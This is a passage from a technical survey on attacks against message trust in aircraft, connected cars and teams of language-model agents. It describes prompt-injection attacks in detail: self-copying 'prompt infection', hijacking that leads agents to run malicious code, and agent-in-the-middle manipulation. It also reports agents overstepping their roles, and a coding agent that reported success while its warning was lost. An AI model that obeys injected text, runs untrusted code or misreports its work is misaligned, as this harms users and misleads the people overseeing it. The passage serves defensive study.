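A TCAS message has at most 112 bits of content, too few for the 512-bit signature on a car's message. Even if a signature fit, the standard would still require equipment to accept any correctly addressed message. New aircraft that ignored unsigned replies would no longer detect older aircraft, but accepting those replies would let an attacker pose as an older aircraft. The designers of a last-resort alarm prefer a false alert to a missed collision threat, so they have good reason to keep accepting unsigned replies until nearly every aircraft has new equipment. ACAS X will not change this soon, because it is due only in the 2030s and has to work alongside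 TCAS.

Longo and colleagues consider physical checks more practical, since each airline can add them without waiting for others. A receiver could measure the vertical angle from which a reply arrives and compare it with the reported altitude. An attacker would then need an antenna above an aircraft to order it to descend. The receiver could also use the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency caused by motion, to test whether the sender is approaching.

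Another option is to find the attacker quickly. *Unknown Target* describes a way to locate a transmitter from data that aircraft already broadcast when they receive an advisory. In simulations its median error was 855 metres, and for the Washington incident, data from two encounters narrowed the search to about 4.3 square kilometres. The method would have helped the authorities switch off the source, but only after the first pilots had received false orders.

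Physical evidence can also take too long to collect. Hatami and colleagues describe a way to authenticate recordings by the faint traces that the electricity grid leaves in them. The method needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, so an operator could use it to check a spoken command, but it is too slow for a relay that protects the grid on a four-millisecond cycle.

GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the FAA had not completed its assessments of spoofing and related radio threats. The text links between pilots and controllers also have weak authentication, so an attacker could send a false cancellation of a flight clearance. On present evidence, TCAS still makes flying safer despite its unauthenticated channel, because it prevents real collisions every year and known false alerts have been rare.

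### Impersonating a software agent

In a team of language-model agents, a line of text such as "from the planner" does not prove that the planner wrote the message. The receiving agent relies on the software that delivers the message to identify the sender.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an "Agent-in-the-Middle" attack, in which every agent on the team is honest but an attacker intercepts and manipulates the messages between them. The attacker uses its own language model to write harmful instructions that suit the conversation and to improve them through reflection. The manipulated messages have to fit the agents' roles, so a message to or from a programming agent, for example, may have to look like code.

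The experiments tested the attack on several software frameworks and communication structures, including chains (in which each agent passes its work to the next), trees, random networks and complete networks (in which every agent can reach every other). All were vulnerable. The experiments assume that the attacker can already rewrite messages, so they measure the resulting damage but not how often attackers gain that ability. If the receiving agent's software checked signatures, it would detect the altered messages, provided that the attacker had no access to the keys.

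Newer studies suggest that protecting messages in transit would leave much of the danger in place. *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi Modal Multi Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared several ways of attacking groups of agents that answer questions about images. Interfering with the agents' reasoning worked better than corrupting their messages or the links between agents. The attacks succeeded in up to 78.3% of cases, and more than half of the successful ones led several agents to the same wrong answer.

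*ATLAS* describes an attack that searches for a chain of delegation through a company's agents that will carry out a harmful request. If an agent agrees to the request but does not carry it out, the attack tries another chain. It achieved 85.9% of its goals in tests with four models and 25 objectives, in settings such as healthcare and finance. This rate is not comparable with the earlier study's, which counted wrong answers rather than harmful goals. Checking signatures would not stop the attack when honest agents pass the request along, because each handover has a genuine sender.

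Signatures are also much less useful when agents rewrite what they receive. If an outside agent signs a report and the reading agent sends the coder a summary, the reading agent can sign the summary, but the original signature no longer matches the text. Yang and colleagues warn that translation and summarising can remove the record of where a message came from, even if every exchange is valid. The reading agent could attach the signed original, but this would make messages longer and put more private data in circulation.

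### When new identities cost nothing

An attacker needs another enrolled device to appear as another 20 cars, but on many online services can add another software agent just by signing up again. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz found the site's database exposed and counted about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. This supports reports that relatively few people were behind the accounts, but the average does not show how unevenly the accounts were distributed among them. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said that a single agent of his had registered 500,000 accounts because the site did not limit sign-ups. If the 1.5 million included all of these, a third of the registered agents were his.

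On a shared channel with open sign-up, the number of accounts that support a claim therefore does not show how many people or independent agents support it. Yang and colleagues make the same point about guarantees that depend on the share of dishonest members, which mean little unless the system controls who can join and how members can create new ones. A service could require every agent to have a verified owner and limit the number of agents per person. It would then face the same conflict as the cars, because its operator could link everything that a person's agents do. A published description of each agent, such as the agent card in A2A, does not show how many agents belong to one owner.

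### What a valid signature proves

If a signature is valid, somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this message. If the certificate is also valid, a recognised authority issued it for that key, and the receiver has no record that anyone has revoked it.

A message with a valid signature may still come from a signer under an attacker's control. Cars are supposed to keep their keys in secure hardware, which makes the keys hard to copy, but hacked software in the car can use that hardware to sign any message. A language-model agent that has followed instructions on a hostile web page also signs its next message with its own genuine key.

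A message's content may also be false. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that deliberately reports its position as three metres to the left of its true position. Oncoming drivers receive collision warnings, even though every message that triggered them passes the signature check.

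## When a genuine sender reports something false

In *data fabrication*, a participant with a genuine identity sends a false report. The car that misreports its position by three metres does this, and the reading agent in the software team would too if it announced a patch that did not exist.

Signatures can't prevent false reports from a genuine sender, because a car signs each message only after filling it in. An attacker who can't break into the radio unit can still feed it false readings from another of the car's computers, as Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*. The attacker may also be the owner, who has unlimited access to the car. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) gives this limit of signatures as the main reason for *misbehaviour detection*, software that looks for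 false content in correctly signed messages.

VeReMi, a public dataset for testing software that detects false reports from cars, includes cars that always broadcast the same position, cars that add a fixed offset to their true position, and cars that make up a new position each time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) also uses VeReMi's examples of cars that send correct values too late, after they have moved on.

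### One car and a traffic signal

Chen and colleagues studied how a single car sending false data could affect a traffic signal. The Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which the US Department of Transportation sponsored, receives basic safety messages from approaching cars and plans which lanes get a green light, in what order and for how long. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it reduced total delay by 26.6%. Delay is the extra time a car takes compared with driving through at the speed limit without stopping.

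I-SIG uses each car's speed and position to estimate when it will reach the stop line, then searches for the plan with the lowest total delay. It has to finish planning within the shortest permitted green light, usually five to seven seconds, on a slow roadside computer. The developers therefore limited it to two planning stages, which give each lane only one green light per plan. Because of this limit, one car can matter even though a junction often has more than 100.

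The software first looks for plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, and compares delays only among those. If a car reports that it will arrive very late, the software extends that lane's green light to include it, up to the maximum length, while drivers in other lanes wait. Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage". The attacker doesn't have to drive through the junction, because a car parked at a nearby petrol station can falsely report a position on the road.

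The researchers took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic and tried every possible false report on each. The most damaging report for each snapshot raised total delay by 68.1% on average. Suppose drivers at a junction lose 100 hours a week under the old signals. I-SIG reduces this to 73.4 hours, but one car sending false reports raises it to 73.4 × 1.681 = 123.4 hours, which is 23.4% more than under the old signals.

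The exact loss is uncertain because this calculation combines a saving from road tests with an increase from simulations. But the attack doesn't depend on ideal conditions. An attacker with an ordinary laptop and a few seconds to choose could add 68.0%. In an hour-long simulation of a real junction, using traffic the researchers had filmed and counted there, the attack added 66.7%.

Planning five stages ahead largely removes the last vehicle advantage, because the software can leave a late car for a later green light. The worst false report then increased delay by 11.5%, and the practical attack increased it by only 4.8% in the hour-long simulation. When all vehicles report honestly, planning two stages ahead causes 6.5% more delay than planning five, so the developers had little reason to see two-stage planning as a serious weakness.

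Longer plans help much less while many cars have no radio. If fewer than 95% of cars have one, I-SIG estimates where the others are. It treats the farthest stopped car with a radio as the end of the queue and assumes one car for every 6.56 metres in front of it. A single false report of a car stopped 300 metres back can therefore make I-SIG count about 45 cars in an empty lane.

In hour-long simulations with 25% to 75% of cars equipped, this attack increased total delay by 133% to 193% under five-stage planning. The last-vehicle attack on two-stage planning increased it by 46% to 64%. The attack on five-stage planning made left-turn queues spill into neighbouring lanes and block them. During one such jam, about 22% of cars needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that equipping 95% of cars would take 25 to 30 years after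 a mandate, and NHTSA has since withdrawn its proposed mandate.

I-SIG could check the messages against sensors that the attacker doesn't control, such as the vehicle detectors that many junctions already have under the stop line. Checking a car's messages only against one another would help little, because the attacker can invent a normal journey.

### Making a car appear or vanish

In collaborative perception, a dishonest member can also send false reports about other road users. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one member could make a non-existent car appear in a victim's view or make a real one vanish. The attack method depends on what the vehicles share.

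Some vehicles share raw points from a laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever each beam hits. To fake a car, the attacker calculates where the beams would have hit one at the chosen spot and replaces the real measurements with those results. Hiding a real car is harder, because honest vehicles still contribute points from its surface. The attacker covers these with extra points, arranged in a shape that the victim's software doesn't recognise as a car.

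Other vehicles share features, the intermediate output of a neural network. Each part of this output corresponds to a place on the road, so the attacker changes the numbers for the chosen spot. If vehicles share finished lists of objects, the attacker can add an entry but can't delete the entries that honest vehicles send.

| What vehicles share | Made a car appear | Made a car vanish |
|---|---|---|
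| Raw laser points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Each figure comes from 300 simulated scenarios with three to five connected vehicles, one of them the attacker. The researchers used a generous rule that counted an appearance as successful if the victim detected anything that overlapped the chosen spot even slightly. The attack on features also requires knowing the victim's neural network, but an attacker would have a copy if all vehicles used the same one.

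The team then recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, and used it to run Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scenario, the victim was turning right at a green light. The attack on raw points produced a phantom vehicle crossing its path in 76% of the scans over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the car. In another, the victim was leaving a parking space while a real car approached from behind. The attack hid that car for 45 scans and failed on the last five, but by then it was too late to avoid it, and Apollo reported a collision. The attacks worked on real sensor data, but the team tested them on replayed drives, not on moving cars.

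### Comparing maps of free space

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence in which the vehicles check one another. Each vehicle draws a map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown, and broadcasts it in about 10 kilobytes. If one vehicle marks an area as free and another as occupied, at least one is wrong. The receiver removes such conflicts from the combined map but keeps its own observations. It then compares the remaining areas with the objects its software has detected. A car detected in a free area may not exist, and an occupied area with no detected object may contain a car that someone has hidden.

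The defence detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%. In the detailed simulation results, it raised an alarm at the right spot in 81% to 84% of all attempts, including those that had failed anyway. The researchers allowed for the attacker falsifying its own map too. In the real-world scenarios, the warning came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. An automated car that brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared can slow down by about 38 km/h in that time.

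The method works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the area. In the simulations, the honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. On a road with few connected vehicles, coverage could be much lower. Even when the maps reveal a conflict, they don't show which vehicle caused it. A majority vote can help, unless liars outnumber honest vehicles or vouch for one another.

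### Shifts of half a metre

Honest maps never match perfectly, so the defence has to ignore small conflicts. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) describes PosePert, an attack that exploits this tolerance. It moves a real car in the victim's view rather than adding or removing one. The shift is at most half a metre per scan, so the false outline still largely overlaps the true one.

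Driving software links each car's successive positions into a track and predicts where it will go next. A few small shifts in the same direction can therefore look like the start of a lane change. In the tests, such shifts typically produced errors of about 1.4 metres in the track and three to five metres in the predicted path.

To measure the danger, researchers have to let the victim react. Many earlier tests did not. According to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), for example, the evaluation in the simulation framework F2MD covers detection and reporting but not vehicle movement. Zhang, Zhang and Mao used a simulator in which the victim drove according to what it perceived:

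- When the attack made a car in the next lane appear to cut in, the victim braked on a clear road in nine of 12 runs. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second.
- When the attack made a stopped car that partly blocked the lane appear to be out of the way, the victim braked late in four of ten runs. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and some runs ended in a crash.

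The samples are small, and on some roads where the victim had braked, a repeat run gave a different result. The attacker also knew the victim's perception model, which was open-source research software. Commercial systems may have defences that the researchers could not test.

Existing defences rarely detected these shifts. With thresholds that produced false alarms in 5% of clean cases, a method that compares free space caught 5% to 13% of attacks, and two methods that compare features caught 4% to 9%. Random guessing would catch 5%. The feature methods compare entire maps, and PosePert changes less than 0.3% of the map.

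The proposed defence, PoseGuard, checks only objects that could affect the car's next move. If the shared data and the car's own sensors disagree about one of them, it compares the features that each vehicle sent for that spot. At the same false positive rate, PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated traffic and about half in data from real vehicles. It detects PosePert mainly because the attacker has to exaggerate its features to outweigh those of honest vehicles. In single-scan tests without this exaggeration, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of attacks in simulated traffic, but the attack placed the car accurately in only 42% to 68% of cases, down from 75% to 94%.

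### Physics, own sensors and consensus

A *plausibility check* tests whether a report could be true. In *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), the receiver drops a report if the sender claims to be beyond radio range, or if the claimed distance doesn't fit an estimate based on the radio signal. The receiver doesn't lower the sender's trust score, because the estimates are noisy and doing so would penalise too many honest cars. The check doesn't work on forwarded reports, since the signal comes from the car that forwarded them. It also tests only the sender's position, so a car that is honest about its own position can still report another car that doesn't exist.

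*Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking reports about other objects by calculating whether the reporting car could have seen the object from its position. Attackers can adapt to such checks. Zhang and colleagues tested an older check that looks for laser beams passing through supposedly solid objects. It caught 77.7% of their original attacks on raw points, with 3.9% false positives. When the attacker stopped the fake beams at the first surface, the check did little better than guessing, and the attack still worked more than 70% of the time.

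A car can also compare reports with its own sensors, which a remote attacker cannot falsify through the shared channel. These sensors provide strong evidence where the car has a clear view, but they can't check anything behind a building or a lorry. When Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that relied on the receiver's own map, its detection rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower than that of the version with shared maps.

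*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROBOSAC, which relies on *consensus among sampled partners*. A car first detects objects alone. It then picks a few partners at random, adds their data and detects objects again. If the two results are similar enough, the car uses the second. Otherwise it tries another group, and if no group passes, it relies on its own sensors.

If a share η of the partners are attackers and the car picks s partners at a time, the chance of finding at least one group without attackers in N attempts is:

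p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N

If one of five partners is an attacker, a group of three has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of containing no attacker, and seven attempts have a 99% chance of finding at least one such group. The formula slightly overstates the overall chance because it treats each choice as independent. With exactly five partners, the chances are 40% for one attempt and 97% for seven. Each attempt took 27 milliseconds on the researchers' hardware, so seven fitted into the 200 milliseconds between scans.

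Li and colleagues measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the software misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. A car scored 63.5 alone and 81.3 with five honest partners. With an attacker and no defence, it scored 39.7, worse than it did alone. The ROBOSAC defence raised the score to 77.3, recovering most of the benefit of communication.

The method assumes that an attack changes the result dramatically, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks might get through. ROBOSAC caught no more than 5% of PosePert's attacks. Honest partners also change the result when they reveal hidden cars. A strict threshold could therefore reject the most useful information, but loosening it could let more attacks through.

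Attackers can turn these checks against honest cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, designed roadside objects that laser scanners detect from some directions but not from others. An honest car that misses the object contradicts its neighbours, and the defence flags it as untrustworthy. This happened in up to 87.76% of scenarios, even though nobody had hacked a car or sent a false message. Excluding the honest car also removes whatever only that car could see. As a partial remedy, each car can mark the areas where its data looks doubtful, so that others ignore those areas when judging trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100%. Increasing a check's sensitivity to small lies still raises the risk that it will penalise honest disagreement.

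### The area nobody else can see

Shared reports are most valuable where the receiver can't see, which is also where it has the least evidence to check them. Antonopoulos and colleagues tested collaborative perception at a roundabout, partly in simulation. One vehicle alone could see about 23% of the scene. Sharing data among six vehicles increased coverage by 260%, to roughly 83%. Almost three quarters of the covered area was therefore outside that vehicle's own view. Other vehicles could confirm some of the reports about this area, but not those about places that only one vehicle saw.

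Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider attacks in such blind spots less dangerous because these areas are usually far from the victim. In their example, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres away. That may be far enough in a traffic jam, but a car at the blind junction described earlier could not stop within 20 metres. A false report from behind the building could make a car brake unnecessarily, and a missing report could leave the driver without a warning.

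A false report that a car is coming has different consequences from a false report that the road is clear. If an unconfirmed report says a car is coming, the receiver can slow down gently and lose a few seconds. If it says the road is clear, the receiver can drive as cautiously as it would have without the message. An attacker could still cause delays and some unnecessary braking, but could not easily make the car less careful than it would be alone.

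### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that catches 91.5% of attacks with 3% false positives sounds reliable, but its usefulness also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an attacker interferes with one exchange in 1,000. Among a million exchanges:

- 1,000 are attacks, and the detector catches 915 of them.
- 999,000 are honest, and the detector raises a false alarm in 29,970 of them.

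Only 915 of the 30,885 alarms, about 3%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The share of real alarms would be higher near an active attacker and lower on most other roads, where attacks would probably be much rarer than one in 1,000.

If a car exchanges data ten times a second, a 3% false positive rate means a false alarm about every three seconds. Some of these would be easy to ignore, since Zhang and colleagues found that more than 80% of false alarms concerned places over 60 metres from any honest vehicle. Ignoring 80% of the false alarms without missing any attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 13%.

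These numbers matter most when cars report suspicious messages to the authority that can revoke certificates. If the authority revoked the sender's certificates after every alarm, it would punish about 33 honest senders for each dishonest one, so it needs repeated evidence from different times and places before it excludes anyone. A car can't wait for that evidence, but it can ignore a disputed object if its own sensors show that the spot is empty. At a blind corner it might be ignoring a real car, so it should slow down until it can see.

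## Messages that carry instructions: prompt injection between language-model agents

The software that receives a car's message treats the number in the speed field only as a speed, so a false number there can't become a command. A language-model agent has no such protection. The developer's rules, the user's request, a web page and another agent's message all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model infers from the wording and context which parts to act on. Developers can mark where each part begins, but the model has only been trained on examples to take those marks into account, which doesn't guarantee that it will.

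*Prompt injection* is text that a language model receives as material to read but obeys as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker hides it in a web page, file or email that the agent reads while working for someone else. In a group of agents, an injection can also reach agents that never open the hostile page. Sharma and King (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, call this "agent cascading injection".

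### From a web page to a running program

Suppose the library patch in the earlier example is fake. An attacker has planted the announcement on a web page, with instructions for developers to run an installer from a certain address before testing.

The attack succeeds even though every agent does its job and every message comes from its stated sender. The reading agent is supposed to report what pages say, so it sends the planning agent a short, accurate summary that includes the address. The planning agent turns findings into steps, so it adds "install the patch" to the plan. The coding agent takes orders from the planning agent, and installing software is a normal part of fixing a bug, so it runs the attacker's program with access to the user's files.

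If the coding agent had read the page itself, it might have noticed that the site was unofficial or that the announcement was in hidden text, and refused. The summary leaves out these warning signs and has more authority because it comes from a team member. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) compares this to the *confused deputy*, an old problem in computer security in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

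Besides passing on content, agents send each other status reports, error messages and progress updates to coordinate their work. A coordinator relies on such reports to decide which agent to call next. If it distrusted them all, it could not recover from a failed download or a missing file. A false error report can therefore redirect the whole team, even if it contains nothing that looks like an attack. The security firm Trail of Bits, which published *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), released working demonstrations of this kind of attack.

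### Prompt Infection

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied injected text that copies itself. The text instructed the first agent to drop its task, follow the attacker's instruction and repeat the whole text in its output, so that the next agent would receive it. They tested this on chains of agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and the others planned, summarised, edited or wrote. The tests on scams, malware and manipulated content used 360 pairs of user requests and attacks. To steal data, the attack had to steer at least three agents: one to read the document, one to fetch the records and one to write code that sent them out.

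In most tests that did not involve data theft, self-copying prompt injections worked better than injections that did not copy themselves. When all agents could read the full message history, self-copying injections had a success rate 14% higher with GPT-4o and about three times as high with GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the history, self-copying injections succeeded about 20% less often, because a single agent that ignored the injection stopped it from spreading. Injections that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent.

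Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, the model had mostly ignored the injected text (66% of failures with self-copying text, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5). In failed attacks on GPT-3.5, the model more often did nothing or made a mistake while trying to comply. GPT-4o's skill therefore helped the attacker once the model started following the injected text.

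The injected text could also manipulate which memories an agent recalled. In a simulated town, agents talked in pairs and later recalled the memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. GPT-4o rated the injected text 1.94 out of 10 for importance, and the infection soon died out. When the text included a request for the highest score, GPT-4o rated it 10, and the infection reached every agent in towns of 10 to 50 agents.

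### Control-flow hijacking

Triedman and colleagues attacked teams whose agents were all honest. In their main test, a user asked the team to look at a web page. The page led the agents to download a file containing a false error report that the file could be opened only by running it. Running it would have given the attacker control of the computer. The researchers tested three widely used software frameworks, with 60 runs for each combination of model and coordination method. The last row of the table shows how often agents ran harmful code when the user simply asked them to.

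| Setup | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, coordinator with a task record | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, coordinator without one | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents take turns | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| Direct request from the user | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

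GPT-4o never ran harmful code when asked directly, but agent teams built on it did so in 58% to 90% of the hijacking runs. A model's refusals in conversation are therefore a poor guide to how a team built on it will behave. Older injection texts, which openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, almost never worked on these teams.

In the logged runs, teams sometimes executed malicious code despite a member's caution. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put a warning in its output, but reported success to the coordinator. The coordinator never received the warning and ordered the coding agent to run the code.

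### Fourteen routes and 1,356 test cases

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) list 14 routes for attacking a team of agents: three through user input, four through tool output, four through messages between agents, and three through manipulating the coordinator. They tested all 14 on a team of six agents with different roles, such as retrieving documents, writing code and checking compliance. Four of the six overstepped their role in at least one test, even with safety rules in their instructions. Attacks through tool output succeeded 43% of the time, compared with an average of 31.2% across all routes. The presentation does not name the models, so we can't tell from these figures whether newer models resist better.

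*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark of 1,356 cases. Each combines an ordinary task with one of 28 attacks, which enter through an agent's inputs, its role description or a message in transit. The attacker controls one agent and tries to hijack the team, disrupt its work or steal data. With GPT-4o mini on programming tasks, hijacking succeeded in every case against MetaGPT and against a team that debates its answers, but in only 20% of cases against CAMEL. CAMEL also solved just 14% of the programming tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 51% to 58% for the others. An and colleagues conclude that CAMEL often failed to carry out the injected instructions rather than resisting them.

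The task mattered as much as the design. Hijacking always succeeded against the debating team on programming tasks, but in only 17% of cases on mathematics. An and colleagues suggest that code is easier to attack because it is long, executable and sensitive to small changes.

### Have stronger models closed the gap?

In *ACIArena*, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4o mini than against the larger GPT-4o, which matches Lee and Tiwari's finding that a more capable model is not necessarily safer. But both models date from 2024, and An and colleagues could not afford to test newer ones such as GPT-5.

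System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show large improvements since then. A card Anthropic released in February 2026 covers an agent that operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on this agent succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would have brought the rate to 79%, so some of the test scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

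Later Claude models did much better in other settings. According to Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though the true rate could still be about 2%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

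OpenAI's figures show that its models are still more vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, which arrives through tools and outside content, than to direct injection. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reported low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for indirect attacks. In October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, so one in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about one in 35 indirect attacks.

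Security vendors, who have an interest in finding problems, still find successful attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports attacks that worked on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Training on more attacks does not necessarily help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a result in which it made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

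Stronger models have therefore narrowed the gap but not closed it. The system-card figures also concern agents that read hostile material directly. They don't show how often the same models would act on that material after another agent had summarised it, and the experience with GPT-4o is a reason not to assume the rates would stay low.

### Labelling messages by origin

The simplest defence is to label each message with its sender's name, so that the receiving model can distinguish another agent's words from the user's. Lee and Tiwari found that labels alone reduced the success of attacks by only 5%. A special symbol separating the user's text from other agents' stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through after the researchers adapted the attack to it. Using the labels and the symbol together stopped all attacks. When labels were combined with an instruction never to modify the user's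 orders, 3% got through. The researchers wrote these attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get past the labels.

A label such as "from the planning agent" can be true without showing that the request began on a web page. Paul and Nandy instead attached a signed record of each message's origin and every agent it had passed through, and required receivers to check the record before acting. This reduced successful injection between agents by 91%.

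The drawbacks of labels depend on how receivers use them, because labels do not block anything themselves. If the coding agent rejects every request that began on a web page, the reading agent can no longer pass on the maintainers' real installation instructions. If the coding agent only treats such requests with more suspicion, the decision still depends on the model's judgement.

### Filtering what agents send

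A filter examines each message and blocks or rewrites anything that looks like an attack. An and colleagues compared several defences on programming tasks. The table gives their results for MetaGPT, from a set of runs in which 79.4% of hijacking attempts succeeded without a defence. Delimiters are a form of labelling that puts marks around text from other sources.

| Defence | Tasks solved without an attack | Hijacking succeeded | Disruption succeeded | Data theft succeeded |
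|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 60.4% |
| Delimiters | 18.9% | 67.2% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's task around each message | 51.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Trained attack detector | 25.6% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 60.7% |
| Keeping only information the task needs | 44.4% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 9.8% |

The detector more than halved the team's ordinary success and did not stop the attacks. An and colleagues explain that hostile messages between agents often lack the features of earlier attacks and can look just like honest ones. Repeating the task worked well against hijacking and disruption but made data theft more likely. Data-theft attacks usually hide the theft inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforces both.

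After each step, the researchers' own defence, ACI-Sentinel, removes everything that isn't essential to the task, instead of looking for suspicious text. It gave the best overall protection for MetaGPT, but in AutoGen 83% of disruption attacks still succeeded.

Filters can work much better against an attacker who is a user of the system. In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, attacked a demonstration system built with Amazon's Bedrock service. The team sent instructions through a chatbot to a supervisor agent, which passed them unchanged to specialist agents. Amazon's built-in filter was off for the main test, but it stopped all these attacks when turned on. Paul and Nandy also reduced indirect injection by 78% by cleaning text wherever it passed from one agent to another. But they report that attackers who adapt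 succeed more than 85% of the time against the best single defences.

A filter that removes commands also removes legitimate ones, such as those in a manual or a bug report. A filter that keeps only what the task needs may discard an unexpected warning. For example, the reading agent may notice that the library has a new owner, which could be the only sign of an attack but may look irrelevant to fixing a bug. The voting experiments showed that agents already tend not to volunteer facts that only they know, and this kind of filter could make that worse.

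### Separating planning from reading

A more radical approach is to keep untrusted text away from the agent that makes the plan. The planning agent sees only the user's request and decides on the steps before any agent opens a web page. A separate reading agent, with no other tools, answers narrow questions about the page. An ordinary program then inserts each answer into the step that needs it, without showing the answer to the planning agent.

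For the library bug, the plan might be to find the newest version number, download that version from the official package store and run the tests. The hostile page could make the reading agent return the wrong number, but it could not add a step that runs an installer from another address.

An and colleagues argue that robust system design of this general kind protects better than defences that rely on a model to recognise attacks. However, almost all the studies they cite tested single agents, and *ACIArena* did not test such designs, so it does not show how large the benefit would be for teams of agents.

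The drawback is clearer. If the reading agent discovers that the maintainers have abandoned the library, it cannot suggest a different plan. Triedman and colleagues note that much of a team's value comes from trying another approach when the first one fails, and a fixed plan loses most of that value. Separation may also hide danger from the agents that act. In the browser experiment described earlier, specialist agents that saw only a small part of a harmful request carried it out more often than a single agent did. The attacker in that experiment was the user, and a planner that trusts the user's request offers no protection against a malicious user.

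### Do fixed message formats solve the problem?

Agents could also exchange messages in a fixed format, as cars do. The reading agent might be allowed to send only a library name from an approved list, a version number, and "yes" or "no" for whether a patch exists. If an ordinary program rejects everything else, a sentence telling the coding agent to run an installer can't get through. This approach has some practical support, since Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and run into trouble when they act as peers.

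The protection depends on every field being narrow. The security company Reco planted an instruction in a customer record and gave the record to an agent running Claude Fable 5. The agent's rules were to treat record fields as data and never follow instructions in them, but it followed the planted instruction and looked up an unrelated company's deals. This is a single case, but it shows that a free-text field can still carry a command, even to a recent model.

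*ACIArena* gives mixed evidence on whether looser kinds of structure help. An and colleagues credit structured interaction and role descriptions with helping to contain attacks in CAMEL and MetaGPT. But with GPT-4o mini, attackers hijacked MetaGPT and one other team in every programming case. Fixed roles and an orderly exchange of documents do not protect agents as well as message fields that can't hold a sentence.

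Even a narrow field can contain a false value. An attacker who has published a malicious version of the library only needs the hostile page to make the reading agent report that version's number. The message is valid and contains no command, but the coding agent installs the malicious version because the plan is to install whichever version is reported. The traffic signal had the same weakness, since a correctly formatted message with a false position was enough to cause a jam.

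Unit 42's attack had a similar result. It persuaded the agent responsible for solar panels to create a support ticket that granted the attacker a refund and free credits. The ticket had the proper format, and the tool accepted it. Establishing whether the customer was owed any money would have required comparing the claim with billing records, which a format check does not do.

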